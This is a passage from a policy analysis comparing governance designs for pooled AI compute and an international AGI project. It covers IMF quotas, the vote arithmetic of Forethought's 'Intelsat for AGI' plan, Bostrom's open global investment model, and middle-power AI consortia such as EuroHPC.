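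In May 2026 the Executive Board again extended the deadline for members to consent to the quota increase, this time to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). Lawder, a wire reporter, notes that the US Congress had left the increase out of a spending bill in March. In mid-October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was still working to secure approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). On 17 October, ministers on the Fund's main advisory committee promised to speed up the review (PressAfrik, *Dette, conflits et choc de prix*).

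The delay has affected borrowers less than one might expect. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*, describes the review as adding $1 trillion in lending capacity, but the quota increase is worth about $320 billion, and the plan would also cut the Fund's credit lines from richer members. Most of those members have extended their temporary loans to the Fund until the plan takes effect. Six had not done so by October 2025, which reduced the Fund's lending capacity by about 2%. Poorer countries can still borrow, but the money behind their loans depends more on lenders who can decline to renew.

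Realignment, meaning a change in the shares themselves, has moved even more slowly. In 2024 the advisory committee wanted possible approaches to realignment by June 2025. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the Fund, ministers postponed this to spring 2026 and settled for a set of principles.

The resulting Diriyah principles call for quota shares that better reflect the world economy, protection for the shares of the poorest members, and no large changes for any member in a single review. These aims conflict because shares must add up to 100%. If China gains and the poorest lose nothing, the other members' combined share must fall, and middle powers such as Belgium are among those with the most to lose. The G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, still welcomed the principles as a milestone.

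Members have agreed to work on a new formula, and its effect on their votes will depend heavily on how it measures output. Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a Bulgarian commentary, gives the United States 14.83% of world output in 2025 and China 19.61%, and concludes that the United States would lose its veto if quotas followed economic weight. Those figures adjust for local prices. At market exchange rates the American share is about a quarter, so a formula that used market GDP alone could give the United States more votes than it has now. Bessent, who also wants a new formula, can therefore call for quotas that reflect members' positions in the world economy without offering to give up the veto.

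A significant shift in vote shares at the seventeenth review, due in 2028, would be the first since 2010. Nordquist and Christoph (2024) warn that members will consider the outcome illegitimate if it changes neither the formula nor the shares of countries such as India and China. They also note that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role, which makes such a shift seem unlikely.

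### Whether votes should follow money

Defenders of weighted votes compare the Fund to a credit union. *Quotas define members' voting rights and access to IMF financing* describes members paying subscriptions into a pool that lends to those in difficulty. Countries that expect to borrow would want easy terms, and if they could outvote the lenders, the lenders might contribute less. This seems a strong argument for giving creditors considerable weight, but a much weaker one for the present shares, because some of the largest creditors get no votes for much of what they lend. Japan provides 18.39% of the Fund's main standing credit line and China 10.91% of its bilateral loans, both far above their quota shares.

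Defenders can also point out that the poorest members do not depend on quotas alone. The Fund lends to them at low or zero interest through a separate trust, funded by loans and grants from richer members and by the Fund's own resources. Quotas still guide the limits on these loans, but eligibility depends mainly on poverty and lack of access to financial markets. WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026) puts the trust's outstanding and promised credit at about SDR 27 billion in April 2026, compared with SDR 144 billion for ordinary lending. The trust accounts for about 16% of the total, whereas low-income countries got 3% of the SDRs distributed by quota in 2021. The two groups of countries are not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that lending by need does more for poor states than distribution by quota.

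Researchers cannot easily test whether a member's own votes affect the loans it gets, because countries with large quotas also have large economies. Barro and Lee (2005), in *IMF Programs*, found that loans were larger and more frequent for countries with bigger quotas. Some of that link is mechanical, since borrowing limits are percentages of quota. Barro and Lee also found larger and more frequent loans for countries with more nationals on the Fund's staff and for countries with closer political and economic ties to the United States and the main European shareholders.

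Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found a better test of the effect of alliances by studying temporary members of the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's 15 members serve two-year terms, during which the great powers have a reason to want their support. Joining the Council does not change a country's IMF quota, so its own voting weight cannot explain any difference in treatment. *Global Horse Trading* (2009), which covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, shows that temporary members were more likely to have an IMF programme, though their loans were no larger. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), which covers up to 314 loan arrangements between 1992 and 2008, shows that Council members' loans had about 30% fewer conditions.

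Dreher and Jensen (2007), in *Independent Actor or Agent?*, similarly found that loans to American allies came with fewer conditions, especially before elections. The number of conditions is an imperfect measure, since one demand to cut public wages may hurt a country more than five about accounting. Still, the studies suggest that a small state's treatment depends more on its value to the large shareholders than on its own votes. If so, a few extra votes would help such a state less than clear rules about what it must do to get a loan.

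### What would carry over to compute

The Fund's borrowing limits would work badly for compute. If every member borrowed its normal maximum, the loans would total six times the sum of all quotas. The Fund can promise this much because few members need help at once, and only 18 received financing in the year to April 2026. But governments and companies want compute all the time, and a new model may increase demand everywhere at once. If a body with 100,000 chips copied the Fund's quotas and limits, Ethiopia's share would be about 60 chips and its limit about 360, but the body would need 600,000 chips to honour every member's limit. Someone would have to decide who waits, and the Security Council studies suggest that countries friendly with the largest members might wait less.

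In a compute pool, the largest contributors would also compete with other members for chips. The United States can have a very large borrowing limit at the Fund without taking anything from Ethiopia, because it does not borrow, but it would probably use its full share of a compute pool every day. The pool's members could not create chips by a vote, as the Fund creates SDRs. A member can repay money it borrows from the Fund but cannot return an hour of computing, although someone else can use the chip afterwards.

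A separate fund for poorer members would be easier to copy in an AI body. Contributors could set aside a fixed part of the pool, and the body could allocate it by need. Donors might be less generous than they are with money, since they could have used the same chips to train their own models. A fixed percentage in the charter would protect recipients better than pledges that donors renew every few years. The body could also adopt basic votes, and the leading states would lose little, probably because these votes confer little power.

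An 85% threshold and reviews every five years would work in a compute body much as they do in the Fund, but might favour different countries. The Fund's slow reforms have protected the United States as faster-growing economies gained on it. If the American lead in compute keeps growing, slow reform would instead protect weaker states' original shares. The United States could respond by contributing only what its original quota required and keeping its newer chips outside the pool.

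## Intelsat for AGI: a consortium in which the United States would hold 52%

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that all members agree to do their most powerful training inside one joint project. This is one way to stop a leading state from keeping its best chips outside a shared pool. The plan takes its working name, "Intelsat for AGI", and many of its rules from the satellite consortium. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who now do it, however expert they are. The United States would hold 52% of the votes.

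The author calls the plan tentative, expects many details to be wrong, and adds a short draft treaty to make them easier to criticise. The treaty differs from the plan's summary in several places, and some of the differences change who can block a decision.

### Founders, later members and outsiders

The consortium would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. The plan leaves out Taiwan, which supplies the most essential part, to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get cheaper equity in return for access to its chip factories. China could also join later, but it is not a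 founder because the plan assumes that the United States would not accept it as one.

| | Votes | Profits | Frontier chips | Models | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | United States 52%, the other eight 15% together | In proportion to investment | Can buy | Paid access through an API, plus a fragment of the encrypted weights | Contribute money or services; no unapproved training above 10^27 operations |
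| Later member countries | In proportion to what they buy of the 23% on sale | In proportion to investment | Can buy | Paid access through an API | Same as founders |
| Companies that buy shares | None | In proportion to investment | Not specified | Not specified | Follow the project's rules |
| Non-members in good standing | Unclear | Part of a reserved 10% | Not among the listed benefits | Paid access through an API | No unapproved training above 10^27 operations; no cyberattacks or other aggression against members |
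| Countries not in good standing | None | None | None | None | Cut off from all AI-related trade |

The draft treaty also promises countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, and that they will get a fair share of newly valuable resources. It does not define a fair share or name anyone to judge it. The summary promises these countries "cheap" access to models, but the treaty mentions no price and gives access only to models the project decides to open up.

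The surprising item in the table is the right to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which the treaty lists as a benefit of membership. A country that stayed out but obeyed every rule would therefore seem to lose access to a product that many governments and companies can buy today. This is close to the coercion that Dennis and colleagues describe, in which a state restricts a technology so that it can trade access to it.

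The training limit would restrict most states very little at first. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would need some 290 days to reach 10^27 operations. Few states outside the United States and China could attempt this, though the limit would constrain a middle power that planned to build its own frontier model. A member could still exceed the limit if the project approved the run and inspectors could verify that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project could also change the limit as training methods improved.

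### What the United States could decide alone

Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes, so the United States could make them by itself. Major decisions need two thirds. The treaty's list of major decisions is fairly long:

- which company builds the models
- limits on the principles that the AI is trained to follow
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to a private company
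- whether to exclude a country that wants to join and would follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- enforcement, and amendments to the treaty

The list of decisions that need more than a simple majority does not include prices, the division of scarce compute, the level of the training limit or the approval of particular training runs, so a simple majority appears to be enough for all of these. With its 52%, the United States could then approve a large American run outside the project, subject to the inspections, and refuse a similar request from Japan. It would control most of the decisions that matter to a country that mainly wants cheap and reliable access.

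The remaining results here are calculated from the proposed shares, and Forethought does not state them. The nine founders together hold 67% of the equity, just over two thirds. Everyone else can hold at most 33%, a third of a percentage point too little to block a major decision, even if every other country bought shares and voted against it.

The United States would need another 14.7 votes to pass a major decision. Under the draft treaty, it could get them from nearly all the other founders, or from non-founders. The summary also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, a condition the treaty text omits without explanation. Under that condition, any four founders, including the four that joined for their chip industries, could block a major decision.

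The Banzhaf index shows who gains from it. Suppose every share carries a vote, the eight smaller founders always vote as one bloc, and the non-founders always vote as another.

| Rule | United States | Eight other founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions: more than half of the votes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Major decisions in the treaty: two thirds of the votes | 60% | 20% | 20% |
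| Major decisions in the summary: two thirds of the votes and of the founders | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the middle row, the United States can win with either group. In the bottom row it needs the eight founders, whose support gives it 67 votes, enough to win without anyone else. The founders' condition therefore protects countries such as Britain and the Netherlands at the expense of non-founders, who matter only if the founders split. If the eight had equal shares and three of them objected, the United States and the other five would have 61.4 votes and would need 5.3 more from non-founders.

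Company shares make the omission in the treaty more serious. They carry no votes, so each share that a company buys reduces the total number of votes and raises the American proportion. If companies hold *c* points of equity, there are 100 − *c* votes, and the United States has two thirds of them when

52 ≥ ⅔ × (100 − *c*), or *c* ≥ 22.

So if companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States could pass major decisions alone. If the reserved 10% carries no votes either, the total falls to 90 − *c*, and companies would need to buy only 12 points. The text is unclear on this, but the treaty lists influence over decisions as something members receive beyond the benefits of good standing, which suggests that the reserved equity does not vote. The companies invited to join are those worth more than $1 trillion, most of them American, so the American government could gain a supermajority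 without spending any more money.

Unsold shares have the same effect if they carry no votes until someone buys them. The project would sell the 23 points in stages to pay for successive training runs. Before the first sale, the United States would have 52 of at most 77 votes, or at least 67.5%. It could choose the developer and settle the AI's basic principles before any later member joined. In Intelsat, too, the Americans cared most about the early decisions.

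Forethought could prevent this with a small change to the treaty, either by restoring the founders' condition or by requiring two thirds of all equity instead of two thirds of the votes. The second change would help outsiders more, because company purchases would then make major decisions harder to pass. With companies holding 22% of the equity, 78 votes would remain and a decision would still need 66.7 of them, so any group with more than 11.3 could block it.

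### What Kenya would get

Half of the reserved 10% would go to countries in equal parts and half in proportion to population. Kenya has about 57 million people, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If 190 countries were in good standing, with nearly all the world's people between them, Kenya's stake would be

5% ÷ 190 + 5% × 0.007 = 0.026% + 0.035% = 0.061%.

Leaving the founders and China out of the calculation would raise it only to about 0.07%.

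A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board of governors, over 16 times Kenya's share. Kenya's reserved equity might not count towards that threshold at all, because Kenya would not have paid for it and the rule, read literally, counts only investment. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get only about 0.9% from the reserve, which is also below the threshold.

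Kenya could try to buy a seat. By the proposal's estimate, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the project raised that much, a 1% share would cost $10 billion, or about 7 or 8% of Kenya's annual GDP. Some founders might not have seats either. The eight smaller ones would hold an average of 1.9% each, but if they divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%.

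Intelsat let a regional group of small members share a seat, and the IMF puts most of its members into such groups. The plan has no equivalent, but it lets "economic areas" such as the European Union buy equity, so a regional organisation might be able to join as one member. Together, the 54 African countries would have about 2.4% of the equity from the reserve.

The reserve's payments would depend on how profitable AGI turns out to be. If the project earned $1 trillion a year, Kenya would receive around $600 million, or $11 a person. Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, would receive over 40% of Kenya's total, or about $26,000 a person, because half of the reserve is allocated regardless of population. If AI did most of the work in the economy, profits might be many times larger. But the founders can amend the treaty with their own 67% of the votes, so they could reduce or abolish the reserve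 without the consent of any of the countries that depend on it.

### The case for a majority stake

The argument for 52% is mostly about what the United States would accept. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an introduction to the plan and related papers, says that an international project could bring most of its benefits even if other countries had real influence over only a few decisions. Letting the United States run everything else would make American consent more likely and help the project avoid bureaucratic problems. The series also argues that the most likely alternative is American domination anyway, by private companies or by a partnership between them and the government. Compared with that, the eight founders would gain a lot from a blocking vote over the release of weights, while Kenya would gain a little from 0.06% of the profits.

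The United States could keep everything for itself, so the plan needs to give it reasons to share. Partners would help pay for the project. Foreign researchers might be reluctant to help build an AGI that would leave their own countries powerless, and sharing would give them less reason to stay away. The same might be true of leading American researchers who dislike a purely national project. The chip-supplying countries could promise to serve the project first when supplies were short and to refuse customers not in good standing.

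Allies also have more leverage than they had over satellites in the 1960s. Forethought notes that American AI relies on TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Allied governments could withhold these supplies, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a joint competitor like Airbus. Forethought also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. It concedes that most of these measures are far from anything governments would consider today, and would become plausible only if governments believed that AGI was close and that whoever lacked it might lose all power. But even threats that are not very credible might be enough, because the plan asks so little of the United States.

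American consent is easy to obtain precisely because the other members get so little. A coalition of allies with enough leverage to bring the United States into the project might also have enough to ask for better terms, and the plan recommends that a group of democracies form such a coalition before talks begin.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also defends unequal votes on principle. If every country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Votes by population would be fairer at first, but AGI might let countries multiply their populations very quickly, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robot carers, and the fastest-growing country could take over. The paper therefore favours fixed, unequal weights, though it concedes that these might also become very disproportionate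 over time.

A 52% share for the United States fails the same test, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If the reserved equity carries votes, each American would have about 140 times the voting weight of each Kenyan, a greater disproportion than the one the paper objects to. If it does not, Kenyans would have no voting weight. The fairness argument supports some weighting by population, but only the feasibility argument supports an American majority.

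Countries could also benefit regardless of their votes or shares, because a project with no close competitor could slow down. Forethought expects that AI may at some point begin to improve itself very quickly, which it calls an intelligence explosion, and thinks that even a few months' pause during that period could be valuable for checking whether the systems were safe. If the danger is that people lose control of AI, a country outside the project would benefit from the pause as much as a founder. But the project would keep its monopoly only if China joined or fell well behind, and the plan gives China no founding role and no American consent to a larger stake.

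### Whether the design is legitimate

The nine founding countries contain about 9% of the world's people. The author calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to have any international control. The author accepts that this project would be less legitimate than one led by the UN and less likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. A UN project would be harder to bring about, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and might stall in the Security Council.

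*AGI and World Government* goes further and argues that excluding most countries does less harm than it seems. Forethought compares arrangements by how many people have a say. Moving from a dictator, who represents one person, to a coalition of democracies, which represents hundreds of millions, is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Including all 8 billion people would add only one more. The paper also points out that most beings whose interests are at stake are animals, digital minds or people not yet born, who would have no vote in either case.

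This way of counting is good evidence for checks on a would-be dictator, but weak evidence about who should be able to apply them. The United States alone has about 340 million people and the nine founders about 760 million, so by the same measure the consortium seems hardly better than a purely American project, provided that America stays democratic. The billions of people whom the consortium leaves out are also poorer than the founders' citizens, speak different languages and will mostly buy AI instead of selling it, so their governments would probably vote differently on prices, release and the use of profits.

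The paper's other reason for a narrow membership is that wider membership might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. These opinions about domestic politics do not show how governments would vote in an international body, where even an autocrat has reason to fear another country's control of AGI. The difference is large, though, and probably reflects a real concern among the founders about sharing control with undemocratic states.

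Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the plan, says in its footnotes that the author has become more hesitant about the whole idea. AI research by AI may speed up progress less than the author once thought, and companies may solve the problem of controlling AI because their customers demand it. Both possibilities would weaken the case for a monopoly and the case for countries outside the nine to accept a second-class position in it.

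### Enforcing the rules against the majority holder

The smaller founders' votes are of little use if the United States can ignore them. With 52% of the votes, the United States can block any major decision, including enforcement of the agreements, so it could break the treaty and then veto the response.

Forethought proposes putting the checks into the hardware. Half of the project's data centres would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If this is technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a fragment, and two thirds of the founders would be needed to put the fragments together. A known technique called secret sharing can do this by splitting a key so that, for example, any six of nine fragments reveal it but any five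 reveal nothing.

These controls would give the smaller founders more power than their votes do. Six of the eight could decrypt a model without the United States and run it in their own data centres, but they could not pass a vote without it. That may be one reason for an American government to refuse, as it plausibly would according to the Forethought footnotes. In a milder version suggested in the footnotes, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. But if the United States then seized the project, the others could destroy only their half of the chips, leaving it with the other half.

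Encryption also leaves a gap. With ordinary methods, a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, so an army that seized a working data centre might get a usable copy. The kill switches are meant for that case. If any founder could use one alone, New Zealand could shut down the data centres over a trade dispute, but if all founders had to agree, the United States could block any use against itself. A version described in Bostrom's paper on open global investment, discussed below, avoids both problems. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages, and the data centres keep running as long as enough of the messages arrive. Nobody has tried this on anything like the necessary scale, and a host government with months to prepare could perhaps replace the hardware.

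Forethought's earlier history of Intelsat left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. The newer plan proposes an engineering method of enforcement, which most treaties lack, but the United States is least likely to sign the strongest version.

### The leverage of those left outside

The plan promises benefits to outsiders partly out of fairness and partly to give them less reason to cause trouble. Forethought worries that states facing an AGI they do not control might steal the weights, build a rival system with fewer precautions, or attack the data centres. It wants these states to receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but it also wants to keep formal power away from authoritarian governments.

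For China this might be a real exchange, because it has its own developers and chips, and its refusal could ruin the monopoly on which the project depends. Taiwan could also ask for a lot in return. Kenya can offer very little by staying in good standing, because nobody expects it to train a frontier model or attack a data centre. If benefits are given in exchange for restraint, members will be tempted to favour states that could do harm and give less to the rest. A fixed formula for the reserved equity partly protects weak states from this, since Kenya gets its share whether or not other members see it as a threat.

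Good standing is less secure because it depends on a two-thirds vote, and the treaty sets no default if the vote fails. If every country starts in good standing and members must vote to remove that status, the eight smaller founders, with some help from later members, could protect a country that had offended the United States. But the United States could keep a country out alone if good standing must first be won by a vote. The penalty is severe because a country that had come to rely on the project's models would lose them and all other AI-related trade.

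Two changes would make outsiders more secure and take little away from the United States. Under the first, good standing would continue until two thirds voted to end it. Under the second, nobody could reduce the reserve without the consent of most of the countries that receive it. The IMF and Intelsat both had rules like the second, under which decisions depended on the number of countries in favour as well as their financial shares. Neither change would give Kenya a say over what the project builds.

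### Renegotiation after AGI

The draft treaty is interim, and permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought sensibly argues for waiting because designing a government for a world with AGI is very difficult, and people will do it better with more time and help from AI. Forethought also takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, so it wants to avoid settling the constitution too early.

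The same possibility makes the promise hard to rely on. Intelsat's members renegotiated when everyone expected the American lead to shrink. In this case, the talks would come when that lead might be at its greatest, and the plan recommends the project to the United States as a way to entrench its dominance in AI. In the author's fast scenario, the economy might double every year, growing 32-fold during the five years in which the interim shares applied.

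The start of those five years is uncertain too. To count as AGI, a system must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks, presumably including nursing and plumbing, more cheaply than people. AI could transform research and warfare long before it met that standard. If there is doubt about whether a system qualifies, an expert committee decides. Choosing that committee is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently appoint it alone.

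The treaty also does not say what happens if the members fail to agree. Amendments need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could block every new arrangement, and the old one would presumably continue. Its partners would meanwhile have lost some of their main sources of leverage. Forethought notes that American dependence on foreign chip suppliers could end once the United States had its own chip industry, or enough chips to build AGI.

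The smaller founders might still have bargaining power if the kill switches and split weights worked, because the United States could not then use the project's AGI without the cooperation of some of them. Their position after AGI would then be quite strong and would depend little on the treaty's deadline. Countries outside the nine hold no kill switches or weight fragments, so they would need safeguards in the original treaty, such as a cap on the largest member's votes.

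### Shares in AI companies instead of a treaty

Foreigners could also be given a stake in AGI without an international project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies should go on developing AGI and that people, funds and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in them. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. There could be several companies or a single favoured one. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he is not putting it forward out of great conviction.

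The main advantage of Bostrom's proposal is that it could start at once. Company law already exists, whereas a treaty might take years, and private investors would supply money that governments may not have. Bostrom also thinks property rights might restrain the United States better than a new treaty, because rich and influential Americans would own shares in the same companies as foreign investors and would lose money in any seizure. He hopes that rival powers with money in American AI would feel less pressure to race against the United States, though he does not expect them to give up their own projects.

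Votes in the company could be as unequal as in the consortium. In one illustration, class A shares carry one vote, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000, all with the same right to profits. Anyone could buy class A, but B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive class C. If 90% of the shares were class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, the class C holders would own 1% of the company and have 85% of the votes. Bostrom suggests a possible limit of 20% of the shares for any one country. In this example, a country that bought 20% of the company entirely in class A shares would have 1.7% of the votes.

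The larger problem for most countries is the price of shares. Bostrom cites figures showing that the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and he accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence. The main buyers would be wealthy individuals, pension funds and governments with large investment funds, such as Norway and the Gulf states. Kenya would get 0.061% of the consortium free from its reserve, but its government would have to pay about $610 million for the same percentage of a company worth $1 trillion. The share price would already reflect other investors' hopes for AGI, so a late buyer would gain only if the company did better than they expected.

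Bostrom replies that the alternative, a national American project, would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a national project owned equally by all Americans would have one of 0.96. Charities and governments could also buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and taxes on the profits would distribute some of the money more widely.

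He does not calculate a figure for an Intelsat-style project. If each government's stake in Forethought's consortium belonged equally to its citizens, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.60 if the 23% on sale and the reserve were spread evenly over the rest of the world, and about 0.84 if Americans bought everything on sale. Both figures understate inequality by comparison with the figure for share ownership, because they ignore inequality inside countries. But the reserve would reach people with no savings, and open investment has no similar provision.

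Foreign governments would also have a tax reason to prefer the treaty. A company pays taxes mainly to the country where it is incorporated, so the United States would take part of the profits before foreign shareholders received theirs. Bostrom recognises this advantage of a consortium for other countries, along with the greater dignity of a project run by governments.

Owning a share in the company would not give a country the right to use its product. The company would choose its customers and prices, and the host government could forbid sales abroad on security grounds, as Bostrom expects it might. A country could then collect dividends but have no access to the company's best model.

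## Consortia of middle powers: pooling money and chips without the leaders

Several groups of researchers have proposed that middle powers build an AI model together, without the United States or China. Unlike a shareholder in an AI company, a country that helped to build the model could keep a copy of the weights. The group could also avoid giving any one member a majority, whereas the Intelsat-style plan gives the United States 52%. But it would have to find the money and chips itself and decide who may use the model.

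### The proposals

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle powers face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, restrict the service or impose worse terms. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. A joint project could help because training a model costs the same however many people use it. An article about the proposal on the OECD's AI website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training, and each could then run the model as much as it needed.

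*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a consortium modelled on the European aircraft maker. Each country would choose a company or laboratory, such as Mistral in France or RIKEN in Japan. These would form a "Public AI Company" that trains models and offers them through one API. The national partners would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres.

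Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) focuses more narrowly on AI for factories, robots, power grids and hospitals. In these fields, customers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. American companies are also less established in them, though China is already strong in robotics. Governments could create demand by promising to buy the consortium's products. Public authorities in the EU alone spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services.

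| | Abecassis and colleagues | Brookings | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | "Bridge powers" with talent, data and chips, but no list of countries | Japan, South Korea and Europe, perhaps later Canada, India, Australia and others | Ten named countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Britain, starting with four laboratories |
| Cost | Several billion dollars per model by 2028, and tens of billions for infrastructure | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Existing open models first, because a $2 billion frontier model is too large a first step |
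| Compute | Public supercomputers and planned EU "gigafactories" | Shared clusters, perhaps starting with Japan's Noetra project | Pooled from the national partners |
| Votes | No rule | A supermajority for major allocations, with no threshold or voting weights | Legal form left open: a merger, a cooperative or a federation |
| Who may use the result | Members, possibly in proportion to what they contribute | Countries and companies that contribute | National partners, which deploy their own versions |

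The OECD article has no rules on votes or access. Abecassis and colleagues would let the founders decide whether to license a model, run it centrally or release it openly, but do not say how the founders would vote. Brookings proposes a supermajority for major allocations so that no single member can dominate decisions or block them. Whether that works depends on the threshold and each member's share of the votes, which Brookings does not specify. If votes were proportional to contributions and the threshold were two-thirds, a country that paid 35% of the costs could block any major allocation.

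The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European-led laboratory under the ultimate control of its member countries. The first members would be the EU and its closest neighbours, along with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership tiers would let more countries join later without giving them full access to sensitive technology.

### Whether pooled compute can reach the frontier

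Abecassis and colleagues think that the compute middle powers have, plan or could soon obtain is probably enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that consortium members would need to invest much more to keep up afterwards. By their figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The G7 figure excludes South Korea and most EU members, but Abecassis and colleagues put the whole EU at only about 5% of the world total.

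At 40% of full speed, all 79,000 chips would need a year to complete a training run of 10^27 operations, the limit in the Intelsat-style plan. During that year, nobody in the six countries could use them for anything else. The run would cost about $1.4 billion if an H100 rented for $2 an hour, which is close to the Blueprint's projection for the leading run of 2026.

The planned data centres would help much more. The Blueprint projects five EU gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, and 500,000 H100s could finish the same run in about two months. But the schedule has slipped. According to Brookings, the European Commission didn't open the tender, now for up to seven sites, until July 2026, and the first site will probably not operate until around mid-2028.

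By then the frontier will have moved. The Blueprint projects these costs from past growth rates:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The EU tender offers up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. If seven sites shared €30 billion equally, each would have about $5 billion, less than the projected cost of a leading cluster in 2026 and about a quarter of the cost in 2028. Together they would have about $35 billion, which could be enough for a leading cluster in 2028, provided that the sites can train one model together and the private investors agree to use them this way.

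The projections may also be too low. The Blueprint advises caution about them, and its notes mention that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the projected figure. The cost of a run excludes salaries, failed experiments and most of the price of the cluster, which can be used for several runs. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, some 20 times the total hoped for across all the gigafactories. It estimates that a consortium would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

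Clever engineering might close part of the gap. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the leading models while spending less, and they want the consortium to try new methods instead of matching its rivals' size. Leicht disagrees in *The Moonshot*, arguing that middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier, that those that want real sovereignty must compete on methods already known to work, and that anything else is "sovereignty theatre".

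Money and chips may not be enough either. The Blueprint itself says that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of compute and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. It suggests that members could "call home" their scientists, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes anyone born in, say, France who has worked in California for 20 years. It suggests that the consortium would have many researchers to approach, but it is weaker evidence that they would come.

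On these figures, a consortium could plausibly build one competitive model, most likely after the gigafactories open. Staying at the frontier for several model generations looks much harder, and contributors would have to keep paying without knowing whether they would succeed.

### How EuroHPC divides votes and machine time

European countries already pool money to buy supercomputers, mainly for research, through a partnership called the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. As adopted in 2021, its rules in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* list as members the EU, its 27 member states, Iceland and Norway, up to four other countries that take part in EU programmes, and two industry associations, which have no votes. More countries can apply to join if they take part in the EU's research or digital programmes. The EU promised up to €3.08 billion on condition that the participating states at least matched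 it.

A funder's share of computing time depends largely on how much it pays. For the most powerful computers, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the machine and receives the same share of its time. The rest goes to the state that hosts the computer, or to a group of states that share its costs and decide among themselves how to divide their time.

Suppose a computer costs €500 million over its lifetime and has 24,000 GPUs, about as many as Jupiter, a EuroHPC machine in Germany. The EU pays half, three states pay the rest, and the states divide their share of the computing time in proportion to what each paid. The amounts are hypothetical.

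| | Payment | Share of time | Equivalent in GPUs, all year | Votes on this machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €250 million | 50% | 12,000 | 50% |
| Large contributor | €200 million | 40% | 9,600 | 40% |
| Medium contributor | €40 million | 8% | 1,920 | 8% |
| Small contributor | €10 million | 2% | 480 | 2% |

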